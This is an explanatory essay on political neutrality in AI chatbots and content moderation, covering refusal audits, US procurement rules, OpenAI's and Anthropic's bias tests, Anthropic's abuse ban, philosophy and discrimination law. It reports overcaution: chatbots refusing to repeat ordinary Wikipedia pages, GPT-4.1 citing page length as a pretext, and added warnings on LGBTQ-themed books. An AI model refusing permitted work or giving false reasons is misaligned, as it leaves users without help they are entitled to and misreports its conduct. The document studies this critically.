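A single audit cannot show whether a developer later changes its filters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks chatbots every two weeks to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and religion, and records when they refuse.

In September 2025, GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, refused about 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but around 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China. Many refusals had little to do with civility. When GPT-4.1 refused, it usually cited the page's length, though it repeated hundreds of longer pages.

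Late that August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, as Texas passed a law against mailing abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest that political pressure may have played a part but have no direct evidence of it.

The percentages are dramatic partly because each topic had only about ten pages, so GPT-5's 20% was two pages. To test how much the results depended on chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 some pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test. A single request can therefore easily mislead. The size of the change is uncertain because there are no repeated requests from before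 September.

Counting refusals may also miss how chatbots now treat sensitive subjects. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six chatbots about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries and 200 similar books with no such history. Only 30 of 40,800 answers were refusals, but warnings, such as notes about mature content, were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. People had challenged a quarter of those books over LGBTQ themes.

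Some of those warnings were presumably accurate, since about 65% of the challenged books contained sexual content, compared with 5% of the others. Researchers would need to compare equally explicit gay and straight love stories to find out whether chatbots attach more warnings to the gay ones.

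## Neutral procedure as a goal for chatbots and automated moderators

Dai and colleagues showed that GPT-5 had begun refusing to repeat some pages about abortion, but they did not show what an even-handed chatbot would have done. Developers usually take even-handedness to mean process neutrality, the goal that a system treat a text the same way when only the group or viewpoint in it changes. By this standard, a moderator should reach the same verdict on "Republicans are idiots" and "Democrats are idiots", and a chatbot should give equally good help with an essay for gun control and an essay against it.

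If *f*(*x*) is the system's response to a text *x*, and *x*′ is the same text with the two sides exchanged, process neutrality requires *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) to be equivalent for every pair. Outcome neutrality depends on how the system treats the texts each side actually writes. A system can have process neutrality without outcome neutrality, because the posts of people who disagree about politics differ in more than the side they take.

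One way to train for process neutrality is to collect pairs of requests that differ only in viewpoint and reward the model for handling both alike. A looser method is to reward it for showing particular character traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company rewards in its chatbot, Claude, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal and avoiding rhetoric that could "sow division". The second trait resembles a civility rule, and it could affect people who want help with an angry speech more than those who want help with a calm one.

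### The US government's neutrality requirement

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

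The order is not formally neutral, because it gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. It includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in DEI. If an official asks a chatbot why two ethnic groups have different average wages, truth-seeking requires an account of the research, including research on discrimination, but a cautious vendor might worry that the government would treat that answer as dogma. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice.

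The neutrality principle also concerns what developers intend. A developer would not have broken it if a model picked up a political leaning, however strong, from its training text or its raters without anyone deliberately putting it there.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask which outputs the vendor's moderation filters restrict and request the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. Because those requests are optional, an agency could buy a model without seeing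 evidence of how it treats opposing views. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing contracts for much of the government, then spent months drafting a contract clause. In March 2026 it proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles. The June draft was stricter because it dropped that qualification, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft, and that the principles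 were among the main points of dispute.

The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that a formal rulemaking will follow.

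The clause is worded more neutrally than the order, but it is less predictable. No vendor can train a model to meet a standard that the government has not defined, and a later administration could apply the same words to very different answers. The December guidance remains in force, so agencies must still put both principles into new contracts, as the Department of Energy (2026) reminded its contracting staff in May.

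### OpenAI's test with charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal question calls border policy "racist" and mentions children dying, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country does not use its military.

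Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

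Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had the worst bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models were nearly neutral on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias, although The Decoder notes that the difference between liberal and conservative questions appears smaller in GPT-5.

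That difference could mean that the models agreed more readily with angry liberals, or that the liberal questions were angrier. In the published examples on family life, the liberal question accuses conservatives of stripping women of basic rights, while the conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed". People could reasonably disagree about which is more provocative. If Republicans and Democrats had rated how angry each question was, OpenAI could have compared the answers to equally angry questions.

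GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. OpenAI checked the grading against sample answers that followed its published rules for objectivity, so a model scores well by following OpenAI's idea of neutrality. Even those sample answers did not score zero.

OpenAI also applied the grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If 1% of responses were political, nearly 1% of those could be biased without contradicting OpenAI's estimate. Even an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

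### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic published a test closer to the swap described above. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair contains the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, and summarizing evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the tested model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

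| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 did but was far less even-handed, so acknowledging opposing views does little to balance two answers if one is much better argued.

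The comparison may favour Claude. Anthropic ran its own models with the instructions they receive on its website, which ask for political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can change the results appreciably. The instructions don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude, and those companies may configure it to reflect their own values.

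The even-handedness score does not show which side got the worse answer. At a score of 95%, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs are unbalanced. If the left and the right each did worse in 34 of those, the model would have no overall leaning. If one side did worse in 60, the model would lean against that side, but its score would still be 95%.

Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of pairs, which sounds better than it is. The average model passed about 90% of the time, so two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Corrected for chance in the same way as the verdicts on reclaimed slurs, their agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.56. (Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time.)

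Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, as a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. This matters because a chatbot trained to be civil may give such answers to requests it classifies as too heated.

The measure also conflicts with accuracy on some topics. The grader checks for equally strong evidence on both sides, but sometimes one side has much better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that accuracy can then look like bias. A model asked for evidence that the climate is warming, and then for evidence that it is not, should fail a strict version of this test.

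Anthropic still uses the test. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were working with it on a wider review. The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports results similar to those of earlier models on a group of tests that includes this one. Because scores are already close to the maximum, the test can reveal a sudden decline but probably not much further improvement.

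### If one side's users are angrier

Suppose a chatbot fully answers 98% of calm requests and 80% of angry ones, whichever side they come from. Its procedure is perfectly neutral. If half of side A's requests are angry but only a tenth of side B's are, side A will get full answers to 89% of its requests and side B to 96%. Side A's users will then be almost three times as likely to get an incomplete answer or none.

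Neither company's test would detect this. Anthropic pairs each request with a counterpart from the other side and reports no separate results for angry requests. OpenAI does include angry questions, so its test can show whether a model treats angry liberals and angry conservatives differently. But it gives each side exactly one such question per topic, so both sides in the example would receive the same average score.

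To find the difference, a developer would have to weight the results by how angry each side's real requests are. OpenAI already grades samples of real conversations, so it could break down the results by whether requests are liberal or conservative and calm or angry, but it has published only the overall figure. Guessing users' politics from their conversations would raise privacy concerns, although a company could classify the requests without linking them to accounts.

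Whether the difference would be unfair depends on what the angry requests ask for. The chatbot should refuse to write threats against a named official, but if it treats anger as a fault when people want help with a furious letter about a hospital's mistakes, it penalises people who may have good reason to be angry.

The reverse problem could arise with the tone of the answers. OpenAI's test penalises a model for amplifying the user's stance, so a model trained to score well will probably answer angry users more calmly than they write. That protects people from a chatbot that flatters and inflames them. But it also means that angry users, unlike calm ones, get answers in a different tone from their own, closer to the calmer rewording of the complaint about the front door.

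### Abuse aimed at the chatbot

Civility rules now also protect chatbots. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban, which took effect on 12 November, covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research.

The rule is neutral in its wording, but it lacks the usual reason for a civility rule, because insulting a chatbot in private doesn't drive any human reader out of a discussion. The ban makes most sense if the model itself might be harmed, and Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, the rule restricts users without protecting anyone.

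The ban is less than a month old, and there appear to be no published data on whom it affects. The word "sustained" should spare someone who swears once at a wrong answer, and the exemption for frustration should help people whose everyday speech includes more swearing. But software that detects abuse could repeat the errors that toxicity classifiers made with African American English. Anthropic could check by having people review a sample of penalised conversations without knowing the software's verdict, then comparing error rates across dialects and languages. If Anthropic penalises very few users, the sample may be too small to reveal anything except a large difference.

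### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long argued about a similar distinction in how governments act. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes acting neutrally as doing one's best to help or hinder all parties equally. In *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka calls this focus on effects "consequential neutrality" and contrasts it with "justificatory neutrality", which requires only that a government not justify its policies by claiming that one way of life is better than another.

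Kymlicka argues that liberals such as John Rawls want the second kind. If people are free to speak and associate, some religions and causes will gain followers and others will lose them, so freedom has unequal effects. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls likewise defends neutrality of aim and rejects neutrality of effect as impracticable.

A platform could defend a civility rule in the same way. The rule bans insults so that people will stay in the conversation, whatever they believe. If one party's supporters insult people more often, they will lose more posts, which seems fair when they could easily have made the same points without the insults.

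The argument from neutral reasons works less well for dialect, because Kymlicka's defence assumes that people choose their way of life against a fair background and should bear the costs of what they choose. Someone who grew up speaking African American English did not choose a language that classifiers misread. A woman questioned at her own front door did not choose that either, although she chose how to describe it. The argument is therefore strongest when a rule affects groups unequally because their conduct differs. It is weaker when the rule burdens some groups more than others, and it does not justify classifiers that make more errors about some groups than others.

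The stated reason for a rule also has to be the real one. Readers may leave a discussion because it is rude or because they dislike the subject. A rule that protects them from both rudeness and subjects they dislike is not neutral about subjects, even if the people who wrote it never intended that.

Raz believes governments should help people lead good lives, which requires some view about which lives are good, so he rejects neutrality as a goal. A platform that followed Raz could admit that it prefers reasoned argument and generosity to quarrelling, and moderate accordingly. Its users would at least know what it was promoting, but those who disagreed would have little reason to accept its decisions. This problem is more serious on a service that millions of people depend on than on a small forum with many rivals.

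### What American law counts as neutral

American courts use both ideas of neutrality in discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The company had not shown that the requirements measured the ability to do the jobs. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such practices even when the employer does not intend to discriminate, unless the employer can show a business need for them.

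In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. They relied on the Constitution rather than the Act, and lost. The Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, and that challengers must also show a discriminatory purpose. An employer can therefore break the Act with a rule that would be constitutional if a government adopted it.

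The U.S. Supreme Court has usually judged speech rules by their wording and purpose. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), it reviewed a Massachusetts law that kept most people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law mainly restricted opponents of abortion, but the majority held that a neutral law does not become biased merely because it affects speech on some subjects more. The Court still struck the law down unanimously because it restricted far more speech than necessary. For example, Eleanor McCullen wanted to talk to women quietly and kindly, but the law forced her to shout from a distance.

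The majority added that a law is not neutral about content if it aims to prevent listeners' reactions, such as offence or discomfort. Perspective's definition of toxicity depends on such a reaction, the wish to leave a discussion. A law banning comments that meet this definition would probably not be neutral about content, even though the definition names no group or opinion.

In an earlier case, *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court explained why a ban on certain words may also restrict ideas. Paul Cohen walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket that said "Fuck the Draft", and a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that people often choose words as much for their emotional force as for their literal meaning. "I disagree with conscription", for example, would not have expressed how strongly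 Cohen felt. Harlan also wrote that governments cannot forbid particular words "without also running a substantial risk of suppressing ideas".

These speech cases bind governments, not private companies, so Facebook or Nextdoor may ban Cohen's slogan. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to include in its feed are protected speech, which makes it hard for a government to order platforms to moderate neutrally. Executive Order 14319 avoids some of this difficulty by setting conditions only on what the government buys.

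*Griggs* would not help most users either, because the part of the Act it interprets covers employment. It could matter if an employer used toxicity scores to discipline staff for messages on a company chat system. But federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, three months before the order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order cannot repeal the relevant part of the Civil Rights Act, so workers can still sue.

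### Arguments for and against one procedure for everyone

Process neutrality makes moderation easier to predict. Users can follow a rule such as "do not call other users idiots" without knowing how many people from each party have broken it. Under a strict version of outcome neutrality, the permitted level of rudeness might depend on what other people had posted. Process neutrality is only predictable if the software follows the written rule, and a traditional classifier is not given that rule.

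A common procedure also limits favouritism, such as deference to the "conservative partners" that Facebook's executives had been warned about. Outsiders can test a system for favouritism without access to the company's records by swapping the names of parties or leaders in a post. If identical insults get different verdicts, the company will find the result difficult to dispute.

The third advantage is privacy, since the same rule for everyone requires no list of users' races, religions or sexual orientations.

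The main objection is that many different rules would pass a swap test. A ban on swearing and a ban on contempt for immigrants each apply equally to both parties, but they burden different speakers. A requirement of identical treatment doesn't determine which ban to adopt, so the company has to make a choice that is not itself neutral. The procedure can make that choice look technical.

Automation adds to the problem when websites share a classifier, because they then repeat the same mistakes. Suppose three websites each wrongly reject 5% of harmless posts. If their moderators make mistakes independently, all three will reject the same harmless post only once in 8,000. If the websites share one classifier and threshold, all three will reject it once in 20. Each website still wrongly rejects 5% of harmless posts, but more people are shut out of all three. If the classifier makes these mistakes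 because of a person's dialect, it will reject that person's harmless posts repeatedly.

However, a company can correct such a mistake without giving up process neutrality. The two goals conflict only when the classifier works properly and people still object to the result.

### Alternatives to relying on procedure alone

A platform could keep one rule for everyone and publish how many acceptable posts it removed from each group or political camp, along with the underlying counts. This would require classifying users by group or camp, which process neutrality avoids. The platform could limit the classification to paid volunteers who state their identities and share their moderation history, though they may not be typical users. It would also have to choose its measures in advance, since a system cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness when conduct differs between groups.

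Another option is to enforce a rule more strictly against the most harmful violations, as Facebook's Project WoW proposed to do for attacks on five groups. But Facebook found that people disagree about which attacks do the most harm, and that new managers can reverse their predecessors' decisions.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) propose a third approach in *Jury Learning*. Their model uses the text and information about each rater to predict how that rater would respond, whereas an ordinary classifier predicts an average opinion. The platform specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them Black women. The software draws suitable raters from the data, predicts their responses and combines them into a verdict. When moderators chose their own juries, the result changed for 14% of comments.

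A jury's composition can change whether a comment stays up. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the group a comment concerns would call it toxic, compared with 60% of everyone else. A twelve-member jury with two members of the group would cast 6.6 votes for "toxic" on average, which is more than half. A jury split evenly would cast 5.4, and the comment would usually stay up.

This requires a platform to state whose opinions count, a choice that is otherwise hidden. But a model predicts the jurors' judgments, and the people it represents have not read the comment. The model may also reduce people to their demographic group when it has little other information about them. When members of a group disagree as much as the annotators of the n-word did, choosing more of them does not produce an answer that represents the group. Political camps would also want seats on the jury, and people would then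 argue about which jury is neutral instead of which rule is.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can remove every political bias. They borrow Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. A chatbot could refuse a question, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views or be open about its own bias. A society could also have many AI systems with different leanings, so that none has too much influence. Each approach has a drawback. Refusal, for example, favours no side in the answer but leaves the user without help.

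These methods suit chatbots better than moderators. A chatbot can explain three views of abortion in one answer, but a moderator has to decide what to do with a comment, even if it can choose a warning or a hidden reply instead of deletion. The main weakness is that almost any system can be called approximately neutral if nobody defines how close is close enough. A developer could address this by committing to a limit before testing, such as refusal rates that differ by no more than two percentage points between left-wing and right-wing versions of the same request, with separate results for calm and angry wording.
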